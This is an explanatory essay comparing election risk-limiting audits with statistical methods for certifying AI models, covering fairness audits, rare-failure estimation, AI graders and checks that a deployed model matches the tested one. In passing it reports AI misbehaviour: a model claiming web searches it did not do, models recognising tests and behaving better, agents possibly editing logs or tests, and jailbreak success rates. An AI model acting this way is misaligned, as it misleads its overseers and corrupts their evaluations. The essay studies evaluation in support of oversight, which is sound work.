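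The auditors' figures were also incomplete. In Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, they filled in 1,927 tally sheets, but the results spreadsheet has only 1,916 rows for the county. Stark identified 11 sheets missing from the spreadsheet, which recorded more than 3,900 votes. In the original machine count, staff had also scanned at least 12 ballots from one precinct twice, and the audit did not catch this.

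These mistakes don't suggest that Trump won. The 11 missing sheets had 706 more votes for Biden than for Trump, and Stark says there is no evidence that the reported outcome was wrong. The hand count also helped counties discover thousands of ballots that they had left out of the original results. But a full count is only guaranteed to correct a wrong outcome if it includes every valid ballot exactly once. Georgia couldn't show that its count did, so Stark is right that it wasn't a risk-limiting audit.

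Georgia has since become more open. For the May 2026 primary, it published the manifests and machine tallies for every batch in the state, so outsiders can check that the batches add up to the official totals. Outsiders can't tell from those files whether staff counted the ballots themselves or copied the numbers from the scanners.

### Making audits cheaper

Georgia's audits involve so many ballots because they compare whole batches. Stark (2023) proposed ONEAudit, which lets auditors sample individual ballots even when the voting system reports only batch totals. It gives every ballot in a batch an artificial record equal to the batch's average. If 60% of the votes in a batch are for Alice, each record shows 0.6 of a vote for Alice. Individual ballots won't match these records, but the differences cancel out over the batch if its total is right. Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than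 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark estimates that ONEAudit would have needed about 1,300.

With samples that small, most of the work is in preparing the manifest, because somebody has to count every ballot in every container. Fuller and colleagues estimate that this takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in a large state when the margin is moderate. They propose a shortcut in which staff weigh or measure each stack of ballots to estimate its size to within about 10%, and check that the scanner's count falls within that range. Staff then hand-count a random selection of batches, with larger batches more likely to be chosen. If every hand count agrees closely enough with the scanner's count, the auditors can use the scanner's counts as the manifest. They add the small chance that this check missed a serious error to the risk limit.

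Fuller and colleagues calculate that for California, with a 3% margin, the shortcut would make a comparison audit about 438 times faster and a polling audit 27 times faster. These figures come from a model of how long each task takes, and real storerooms may be less orderly than the model assumes. But even a tenth of the predicted time saving would remove one of the main practical objections to auditing a large state.

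Their other proposal avoids the difficulty of finding a particular ballot. Some scanners print an identifier on each ballot as the voter casts it. Auditors normally pick a record and search for the matching paper, but they could instead take a random ballot from a box, read its identifier and look up the record. For a 1% margin in Connecticut, this method needs 55% fewer ballots than the best ballot-polling methods.

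Starting from the paper ballots creates an opportunity for cheating. A hacked scanner could print the same identifier on many of Bob's ballots, so that they all point to one accurate record. It could then invent votes for Alice in the leftover records, which auditors would never check because their identifiers appear on no ballot. Fuller and colleagues therefore add a test for repeated identifiers. The test needs surprisingly few ballots, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday.

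The sample for this test still grows with the square root of the number of ballots cast, so the method suits a congressional district better than a large state. In a large state, ballot polling can take less work unless the margin is very small. The identifiers also have to be properly random, and the ballot numbers on Dominion's scanners were not.

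## Can the same statistics certify an AI model?

A risk-limiting audit can offer its guarantee because an election meets five conditions. The ballots form a finite set, auditors can draw at random from all of them, and people can look at a ballot and agree which candidate it supports. The audit tests a precise claim, such as "Alice received more votes than Bob". If the sample leaves doubt, officials can count every ballot. An AI evaluation may meet all of these conditions or almost none, depending mainly on whether the claim concerns decisions a system has already made or everything it might do in the future.

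| Condition | Election | Hiring tool's past decisions | Chatbot's future answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite set | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random draws from all of it | Yes, with a complete manifest | Yes, if the company hands over every record | No, only from past or invented requests |
| Checkable truth for each item | Yes | Yes, the record shows who was selected | Sometimes |
| Precise claim | Yes | Yes, with a numerical rule | Only if someone defines the harm and a tolerable rate |
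| Full count | Yes | Yes | No |

### Auditing decisions already made

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. A common standard is the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) quotes the rule as requiring every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of male applicants, it must select at least 40% of female applicants.

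A Princeton senior thesis, *Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025), turned this rule into a risk-limiting audit. The auditor samples records, checks the evidence as they come in, and can keep requesting more. On real employment data collected for Local Law 144, the audit detected every violation. When it compared several groups at once, it had to sample 66% of the data on average to confirm that fair tools were fair.

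That share is high compared with an election audit because the file is small. A sample of 600 can confirm the result of a statewide race, but it would be more than half of a file of 1,000 applicants. If a tool barely meets the rule, the auditor may have to read the whole file, which is possible at that size.

The guarantee covers only the records in the file. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that Local Law 144 lets a company leave out some historical data, such as particular time periods, if it discloses the choice. A sample from a file that omits a bad year can't show what happened that year, just as a sample from the batches on file in Lucas County would have missed the two forgotten days. *Auditing the Audits* found that missing demographic data, opaque aggregation and questionable uses of "test data" also weakened the bias audits that companies published.

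A precise rule can also be the wrong one. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that the four-fifths rule is not a legal test of discrimination, and that it misses some practices that deserve scrutiny while flagging others that don't. An audit can establish that a tool meets the rule, but the choice of rule still has to be justified separately.

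Other sequential audits query the system itself. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) gives the example of a credit approval system whose regulator tolerates a small gap between two groups' approval rates. The auditor tries the system on random cases from a fixed pool until the evidence favors compliance or violation, or the budget runs out. The audit often reached no verdict when the gap was close to the limit. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim that their stopping thresholds give an exact guarantee, so the method may save queries but has no proven risk limit.

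It also matters which side has to prove its case. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) describes an audit that starts by assuming a system is fair. An imaginary bettor wins money when the results look unfair, and if she wins enough, the auditor concludes that the system is unfair. The mathematics resembles an election audit's, but an election auditor starts by assuming that the reported winner lost, so weak evidence leads to a full count. In the fairness audit, the system passes if the evidence is weak, so a company could benefit from handing over very little data. That is a reasonable way to test an accusation, but an audit meant to provide assurance should start by assuming that the system breaks the rule.

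### Has the model changed since its test?

A developer can change a model after an evaluator has approved it. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method for detecting such changes. The auditor sends the same prompts to the approved version and the current one, and a program scores every answer for a property such as toxicity. The auditor trains a small neural network on the scores so far and uses it to bet that any difference between the versions will continue. If the two versions behave alike, there is no lasting difference to bet on, so the chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however long the auditor continues. The auditor can also set a tolerance, so that small changes don't trigger an alarm.

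Richter and colleagues tried this on three small open models. They trained each model further to undo its safety training and saved ten altered versions. The test needed hundreds of prompts. It detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time when the model hadn't changed.

A regulator could run this test without seeing a model's weights, though it would need continued access to the approved version. An alarm is strong evidence that the model has changed, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the test covers only the behavior that the program scores, on the prompts that the auditor chose. For example, a developer could make a model worse at refusing requests for malware without affecting its toxicity score.

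### Betting against the weakest group

Red teams usually choose which prompts and groups to test as they go. They follow hunches, concentrate on whatever looks weak and stop when they think they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests can't account for these choices, but an e-process can. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to work out what such a search can prove.

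They call a group of inputs a failure mode if it makes up at least a set share of use (5% in their experiments) and the system's success rate on it is below a required standard. The "model's null" is the hypothesis that no failure mode exists. To test it, the auditor repeatedly picks a group, draws a random case from it, grades the system's answer and updates the evidence.

Suppose the standard is a 90% success rate, and the auditor bets that the true rate is only 70%. A failure has a 30% chance if the auditor is right and a 10% chance if the system just meets the standard, so each failure multiplies the evidence by 3. Each success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or 7/9. After four failures and five successes:

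evidence = 3<sup>4</sup> × (7/9)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 23

This is above 20, so nine answers are enough to reject the model's null at the 5% level.

If the success rate is exactly 90%, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. If the rate is higher, the auditor loses on average. When no failure mode exists, the bet is fair or losing for every group the auditor is allowed to pick. The auditor can therefore switch groups after any answer and stop at any time, and the chance of wrongly reporting a failure mode is at most 5%. Election auditors can check their results after each ballot for the same reason.

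The fixed guess of 70% makes the test less effective when a group's true success rate is higher. If the true rate is 70%, the evidence takes about 20 answers on average to reach 20. If it is 80%, the evidence takes about 160. At 85%, the evidence tends to shrink, even though the group fails the standard. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test a version that estimates the rate from earlier answers. Another refinement helps auditors who need time to find the weak spot. Twenty early successes in a row would cut the evidence to less than 1% of its starting value, so the auditor divides that value among tests that begin at different points. A run of early successes then reduces only part of the evidence.

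### What a pass means

To decide when a system has passed, Zhou and colleagues add an "auditor's null", the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within *m* cases. The system passes if the evidence against this hypothesis reaches 20.

They prove that no valid test can have a useful chance of passing a system before case *m*, because the auditor might be about to find the weak spot. From case *m* onward, the auditor bets in the other direction. If the auditor bets on a 97% success rate, each success multiplies the evidence by 0.97/0.9, or about 1.08, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3. Forty successes in a row would be just enough to pass the system.

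By itself, a pass is evidence only that the auditor was still drawing at least some cases from groups that met the standard after case *m*, and so had not settled on a failure mode. An auditor who sticks to easy questions will quickly pass a bad system, so we can conclude that the whole system is robust only if we assume that the auditor's strategy will always eventually settle on a failure mode if there is one. Even then, the proof applies only as the budget grows without limit.

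Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this danger in experiments that simulated a system answering 448 difficult science questions, of which it had to get 85% right. They kept its accuracy in biology and physics at or above the standard and lowered it in chemistry, to between 25% and 40% in the worst version. An auditor that knew where the weakness was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 answers. Auditors that learned from earlier answers found the weakness more often than those that followed a plan fixed in advance, and the fixed plans frequently passed the flawed system. No method reported a weakness when there was none.

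They also audited a real AI system that identifies patients' social circumstances, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the standard of 83%. But agreement varied from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, so a hospital that looked only at the average would have missed the weak ones. The learning auditor increasingly drew cases from those weak categories.

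The method is more useful for showing that a system fails than for showing that it passes. A red team that finds four bad answers can use it to calculate whether they prove a pattern. A pass is weaker than the result of a risk-limiting audit because, unlike that audit's guarantee, it depends on how clever the auditors are. It is weaker still if the auditors have no real requests to sample and must write their own. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion then applies to the requests the auditors tend to write, which may not resemble real use.

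### The rule of three

A jailbreak may be one prompt in billions, far rarer than a group that makes up 5% of a model's use. The person who sends it has usually searched for it. Lowering the 5% to one in a billion wouldn't help much, because the auditor would still need a strategy for finding that prompt.

Random sampling from all requests doesn't need such a strategy, but ruling out rare failures takes a very large sample. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* random trials contain no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So after *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

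| Clean random trials | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures per billion requests at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

The same rule explains why about 60 matching ballots can confirm a winner with a 10% lead. Thousands of scattered errors can leave an election's winner unchanged, but a single AI answer that helps someone make a weapon may be a disaster by itself.

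The limit also applies only to the kind of requests that the testers sampled. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included. Giving a model every question on a benchmark amounts to a full count, but it establishes only the model's accuracy on that benchmark. If the model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, the limit applies only to its behavior during tests.

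The calculation also treats trials as independent, which is a problem for agents because one that misreads a file in its first step may also do the next 50 steps badly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes agents with memory and tools from its method for this reason. Testers could count a whole task as one trial, but 3,000 day-long tasks cost far more to run than 3,000 questions.

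OpenAI has come closest to sampling real use. Its paper *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, but it left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways and compared the forecasts with its behavior after release. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each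 rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were usually more accurate when a rate had changed substantially.

Other developers should copy the practice of checking forecasts against real use. But the researchers acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations will probably not include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one is about 10%.

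### Why an attacker escapes the sample

Random sampling is effective against someone who attacks an election because the attacker has to act before officials draw the sample. Someone who attacks an AI model can act after the test, trying thousands of prompts until one works and then sharing it.

Suppose a jailbreak appears in one of every billion ordinary requests. A random sample of three million requests has about a 0.3% chance of including it. If testers find no harmful responses in the sample, they can correctly report that fewer than one request in a million causes harm, but an attacker who knows the prompt may still succeed every time. The figure describes the risk from ordinary users, and it stops being accurate as soon as the prompt spreads online.

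Testers therefore need to report results from random sampling and red-teaming separately. The failure rate in ordinary use matters because a model that gives a million people bad medical advice does harm without any attacker. For attacks, the amount of skilled effort it took to break the model is a more useful measure, though it doesn't guarantee security either.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

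Researchers have recently proposed several methods for estimating rare failures without millions of trials. A prompt that a model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for each prompt, then look at how the highest chance rises as the number of prompts grows.

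Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in 10<sup>8</sup> tries, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10<sup>4</sup>. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 will work once in 100 tries, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. Jones and colleagues fit this kind of curve to the ten worst prompts in a test set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth.

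This is impressive for a forecast of events that hardly ever happened in the test. But the method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. The researchers checked it only on prompt sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, mostly by measuring the probability of one particular harmful output. About a third of the worst-prompt forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

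In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) focus on repeated tries of the same prompt. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was sent once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was sent 10,000 times.

To avoid asking 10,000 times, testers can adjust the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, sample answers from that version and correct for the difference. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each such answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, testers can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires white-box access, and the estimate applies only to the exact prompt tested. Angell and colleagues found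 that innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

Failures can also cluster, which testers can use to reduce the number of trials they need. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three models school math problems with interchangeable names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. According to the paper, accurately estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 by random sampling would take about 10 million trials. The researchers needed up to 156 times fewer trials by learning where failures cluster, sampling more heavily there and reweighting the results. This works when testers can list every variation of a task and compute the right answer, which is hard for something like deception.

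Testers without access to a model's internals can search for rare behavior in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers. A tester might find the prompts that give the longest tenth of answers, search near them for prompts that give still longer ones, and repeat. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, three stages reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 queries. But the prompts came from an artificial mathematical distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often people will see the behavior.

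All four methods replace some trials with assumptions about where failures lie, whereas a risk-limiting audit assumes nothing about where the errors are. The four methods are good for deciding what to fix first, but they are a poor basis for a certificate because a failure in a place nobody sampled can violate the assumptions without appearing in the data.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Two election workers can read a marked ballot in seconds and usually agree. Grading a chatbot's medical advice may take a doctor ten minutes, so testers often use another AI model instead. AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* describes a typical case from 2025 in which a testing company put more than 100,000 questions to an insurer's driving-advice chatbot. AI judges graded nearly all the results, but the testers found these judges unreliable without extra safeguards and used human graders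 to check them.

AI judges can miss bad answers and flag good ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a raw score from an imperfect judge is therefore generally biased, and recommends correcting it with error rates measured on answers that people have also graded. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) build this correction into a test that, like an election audit, starts from the unfavorable assumption, in this case that the model's failure rate is at or above a set limit. The model passes only if there is strong enough evidence against that assumption after allowing for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

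The correction works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If the limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, the judge will flag 2.088% of answers from a model exactly at the limit and 2% from a perfect model. To tell the two apart, testers have to know the judge's false alarm rate very precisely. By Feng and colleagues' formula, people would have to grade about 68,000 good answers to give a perfect model an even chance of passing. It would be easier to have people grade 3,000 random answers without using the judge, since by the rule of three, finding no failures in 3,000 answers is enough to establish the 0.1% limit.

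The judge works better as a filter. It would flag about 60 out of 3,000 good answers, and people could read all of those. False alarms would then take a little time to check but wouldn't affect the result. If none of the flagged answers turns out to be bad, the upper limit on the failure rate rises only from 0.10% to about 0.11%, to allow for the 10% of bad answers that the judge misses.

This depends on the 90% being right, and testers may have few real failures to measure it on. The rate may also vary with the kind of answer. For example, a judge may catch every crude insult but miss a subtly wrong drug dose. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves this problem for future work. Human graders also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these carry over into the estimates of the judge's error rates.

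Even tiny error rates matter when testers look for rare events. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a prompt tried 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. An error rate that size could have produced much of the 74% that Angell and colleagues reported for Llama. Their judge is probably more accurate, because it flagged only 17.9% of the prompts for another model, Olmo-3-7B. But it may not be equally accurate on both models' answers, so having people read the flagged answers would be worthwhile.

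### What could replace the full count?

The guarantee doesn't strictly require grading every answer a model will ever give, which nobody can do. A 5% risk limit restricts the chance of approving a wrong result, and there is no such risk when approval is withheld. Election officials need the full count because someone has to take office. An AI model doesn't have to be released, so a regulator could withhold approval until the evidence is strong enough.

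A full count will confirm a candidate who really won, even if the sample was unlucky, whereas a safe model with too little evidence behind it stays unapproved, possibly for a long time. This gives developers a reason to make testing easy, but it also means that a regulator who demands proof of a one-in-a-billion failure rate is in effect banning the model.

Before refusing a model they can't yet approve, testers can draw more cases or have people regrade the answers on which the AI judges disagreed. If that doesn't settle the matter, the developer can make a narrower claim. A model that can't pass for general use might pass as a hospital's appointment assistant that accepts a short list of requests and has no access to other tools. For a claim about last month's conversations, an AI judge could grade every conversation and people could read everything it flagged. That would come close to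 a full count, although it would still miss any problems the judge failed to flag.

For a model that people already use, refusal means withdrawing it or switching off the feature in question, which can't undo harm already done. It is therefore better to escalate before release, or while few people have access.

The rules must also stop developers from repeating audits until an unsafe model passes by chance. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing one audit, it has a 51% chance of passing at least one of 14 independent audits. An e-process lets testers continue the same audit for as long as they like, so a retest of an unchanged model should add to the existing evidence. If the developer has really changed the model, a new audit is fair, but the regulator can set a stricter limit each time on the chance of passing an unsafe version. For example, the limit could be 2.5% for the first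 version and 1.25% for the second, halving again for each later version. The total chance of approving any unsafe version then stays below 5%, however many versions the developer submits.

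## What independent record could an AI audit check?

A risk-limiting audit is reliable only if the paper records it samples are reliable. If the voting software could also change those records, auditors would be comparing two outputs of the same software, and a larger sample wouldn't help. An AI audit has the same problem when the only record of what a model did comes from the model or its developer.

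### Evidence that doesn't depend on the software

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, call a voting system software-independent if no undetected change or error in its software can cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome. In a later version of the paper with the same title, Rivest (2008) suggests testing for this by imagining an attacker who can secretly replace any program in the system. If the attacker can then change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. A paperless voting machine fails this test because its memory holds the only record of the votes, while a scanner that reads hand-marked ballots passes because people can recount the ballots.

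Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the error without rerunning the election. If a scanner swapped two candidates' totals, a hand count would correct them. If malware erased votes that existed nowhere else, officials might notice that votes were missing but couldn't recover them.

Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He points out that confirming that each machine runs the certified software doesn't show that the software is free of errors.

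Philip Stark and David Wagner apply the idea to the whole election, not just the equipment. In a passage quoted by the Election Academy, they say an election should produce "convincing evidence that it found the real winners – or report that it cannot." This puts the burden of proof on election officials, whereas many election disputes put it on the losing candidate. Officials who lost track of some ballots would have to admit it, even if their count was probably right.

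### Checking the paper itself

Auditors need evidence that the ballots in storage are the ones that eligible voters cast. *Evidence-Based Elections* calls the search for this evidence a compliance audit and describes several checks.

Ballot accounting is simple arithmetic. If a polling place received 1,000 blank ballots and sent back 700 voted, 20 spoiled and 280 unused, the figures add up. But if only 650 voters signed the pollbook, somebody has to explain the other 50 voted ballots. As with the ballot manifest, staff must count the paper themselves. Lucas County found its missing votes through similar arithmetic.

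The count of voters also needs a record outside the software. Rivest considers an electronic pollbook software-dependent if it keeps no paper record of who signed in, even if the scanners used alongside it are not. This is because faulty or malicious software could add nonexistent voters to match extra ballots.

Eligibility checks cover errors that a recount can't find, because an ineligible person's ballot looks like any other. Auditors review the signature checks on postal ballots and confirm that officials counted every valid provisional ballot, counted no invalid ones, and gave voters the right ballot for their district.

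Chain of custody is the record of who held the ballots from the time voters cast them. Staff close the ballot boxes with numbered seals that show tampering, write down the numbers and check them before opening the boxes. At least two people stay with the ballots whenever they are not locked up or under surveillance. Without these precautions, anyone with a pen could spoil a hand-marked ballot by adding a second mark.

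Appel and Stark compare trusting a voting system's own electronic record to asking a defendant whether he is guilty. Auditing digital images of the ballots, as some vendors suggest, would not save auditors from handling the paper. They would first have to check the images against the paper, which takes at least as many paper ballots as an audit without images.

### When a machine marks the paper

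Rivest counts ballot-marking devices as software-independent, assuming that enough voters check their printouts. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, object that the definition of software independence leaves out who detects an error and whether they can prove it. Suppose a voter touches Alice's name and the device prints Bob's. The voter may notice, but nobody else saw the touch, and the screen has usually changed by the time the paper comes out.

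Appel and colleagues therefore propose two further requirements. A system is contestable if, whenever a software fault changes the outcome, it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if, whenever the outcome is right, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is, even if the software has faults. Hand-marked ballots meet both requirements if officials store them securely and audit them properly. Ballot-marking devices meet neither, because an honest voter can't prove that a device recorded the wrong vote, and officials can't disprove a false claim that it did. If officials canceled an election whenever a few voters complained, a few dishonest voters could get any election canceled.

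*On the security of ballot marking devices* (Wallach, 2019) defends the machines because they prevent stray marks and votes for too many candidates, and let one polling place serve voters from many districts. Wallach would remove the barcodes from printed ballots, since voters can't read them, and rely on checks during the election to catch a device that misprints votes. Wallach cites experiments in which between a third and a half of participants noticed when a machine changed their choices on its summary screen.

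The strongest evidence that voters can detect altered ballots comes from Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* They gave 64 people a list of candidates to vote for, altered the printouts and told the participants to look for differences. Participants judged 99.8% of 1,440 contests correctly. That figure includes unaltered contests, but the design implies about 224 altered ones, of which participants missed only three.

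Voters can find errors when somebody tells them to look and gives them a list to check against. Those who did this for 40 contests took almost four minutes, or nearly six seconds per contest. In a Tennessee election in 2018, 47% of voters didn't look at their printouts at all, and the rest spent an average of 3.9 seconds in total on 18 contests. Wallach rightly objects that the Tennessee study was not a controlled experiment, but the difference in time is too large to dismiss.

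If officials could get most voters to check their ballots as carefully as Kortum's participants did, few altered votes would survive, because voters would correct them before casting their ballots. It would then matter less that voters couldn't prove what had happened. But nobody has achieved this in a real election, and reminders from poll workers made only a modest difference in the Michigan library experiment, so hand-marked paper remains the better record for voters who can use a pen.

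### What could play the part of paper for AI?

A hand-marked ballot is good evidence because the voter marks it before the scanner reads it, and people can read it without the scanner. An AI audit needs a record that the model didn't write and can't alter.

Logs of real use show what people asked and what the model answered. They resemble cast vote records more than paper ballots, because the developer's own software writes them. The developer could delete embarrassing conversations, and an agent that gained access to the logging computer could change the record of its own actions. Customers such as hospitals can make both harder by keeping their own copy of every exchange and comparing it with the developer's log. Their bills also provide a separate count of requests, much as pollbook signatures do for ballots. The developer could also publish a hash of each day's log, which would expose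 later edits but not conversations left out from the start.

Even a complete log proves only what the model wrote. If an assistant tells a patient "I have booked your appointment", that sentence appears in the log whether or not the appointment exists, so an auditor has to check the clinic's calendar.

Reasoning traces, the notes that some models write before they answer, share a weakness with machine-printed ballots because the same system produces both the behavior and the record of it. The developer may also edit or summarize a trace before an auditor sees it. Traces can also leave things out. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rarely mentioned that it had recognized a test. Traces are still useful for finding problems. If a model writes that it will fake a result and then does so, investigators have good evidence against it, but a trace with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence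 in the model's favor.

Records of outcomes kept outside the model are the closest equivalent to paper ballots. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The bank's records show which payments went out, and the suppliers' invoices and delivery notes show what the company owed. Auditors can draw payments at random and compare the documents without knowing which model the company used. They must draw from the bank's list, because the agent's list might omit the payments that matter. They must also look for unpaid invoices.

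This arrangement is software-independent in Rivest's sense, since a fault in the model can cause a wrong payment but can't hide it from the bank. It is strongly software-independent only if the company can recover the money. A dishonest employee and supplier could still work together to forge an invoice and a delivery note, so the documents need a chain of custody too.

Mathematical proofs are an even better case, because a model can write a proof in a formal language and a separate program can check every step. The check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof or whether its explanation was honest. Anyone who doubts the result can run the checker themselves. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

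Tests of computer code give weaker evidence. When an agent repairs a program, passing all the tests means little if the agent could edit them or the file that reports the results. Someone else should keep and run the tests. Even then, the tests cover only the situations their writers thought of.

### Tying the tested model to the deployed one

Unlike records of past outcomes, a claim based on testing depends on which model produced the results. Before an evaluation, a developer could commit to a model by publishing a hash of its weights, standing instructions and filters. An inspector could later recompute the hash from the files on the developer's computers. But the hash doesn't show which files answered a customer's request, so the developer could keep the approved model on one computer and serve customers a different model from another.

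In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) describe attestation as a way to close this gap. The developer runs the model in a protected part of the hardware, which records the software and weights it loaded. The hardware signs each answer with a key tied to that record, so any change to the model or its settings shows up in the record. A developer that controls the whole attestation system could still cheat, so someone else has to control part of it. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the infrastructure for managing the keys at commercial scale doesn't yet exist.

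A zero-knowledge proof could do the same job mathematically, by showing, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. The main obstacle is speed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that one such system, zkLLM, needs several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

Either method would prove only that users get the tested model. If the test missed a dangerous flaw, every user would receive a correctly signed copy of the flawed model. Rivest raises this objection to checking the version of voting software.

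### Detecting a change from outside

Most developers don't offer attestation, so outsiders have to infer from a model's answers whether it has changed. The model's name is little help, because developers can change a model without renaming it. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with users, and OpenAI reversed it within four days, all under the same name.

OpenAI used to return with each answer a code meant to identify the setup that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt to six model names. They received between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, even when the name included a date meant to fix the version. No code came with more than 18.8% of the answers for any name. An auditor therefore can't use the code to identify the system they tested. A change of hardware could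 also produce a new code, so the different codes don't prove that the models behaved differently.

Chauvin and colleagues looked at probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, then chooses one, and some providers share some of these probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the average over 24 readings with the average over the next 24 and flagged only exceptionally large differences.

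The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, at seven of the ten providers. All but three affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay fixed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training, and at GPT-4.1's prices it costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint. However, it can't tell whether a change comes from a new model or new hardware. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

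The method found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One was a dated version of GPT-4o for which Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 codes. The studies covered different months, but the contrast suggests the codes often change even when the model's answers stay the same.

Customers who buy access through a reseller face a greater risk, because the reseller can save money by substituting a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 didn't match the advertised model's typical answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly when accessed through the official service, compared with about 37% through the unofficial services that advertised it. Zhang and colleagues caution that a mismatch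 doesn't prove deliberate fraud, but a safety evaluation that used one of these services may describe the wrong model.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, identify a model by how often it gives each answer. They ask it five questions, 50 times each, that require choosing from a short list, such as numbers or colors. Suppose the real model picks the number 7 in 60% of its answers and a substitute picks it in 30%. In 50 tries, the real model would pick 7 about 30 times and the substitute about 15. For the four models they examined most closely, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents.

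Harmless changes also trigger the test, which is a weakness. When the reseller served the genuine DeepSeek model but added an instruction such as "answer in lowercase", the test raised an alarm almost every time. An alarm therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model.

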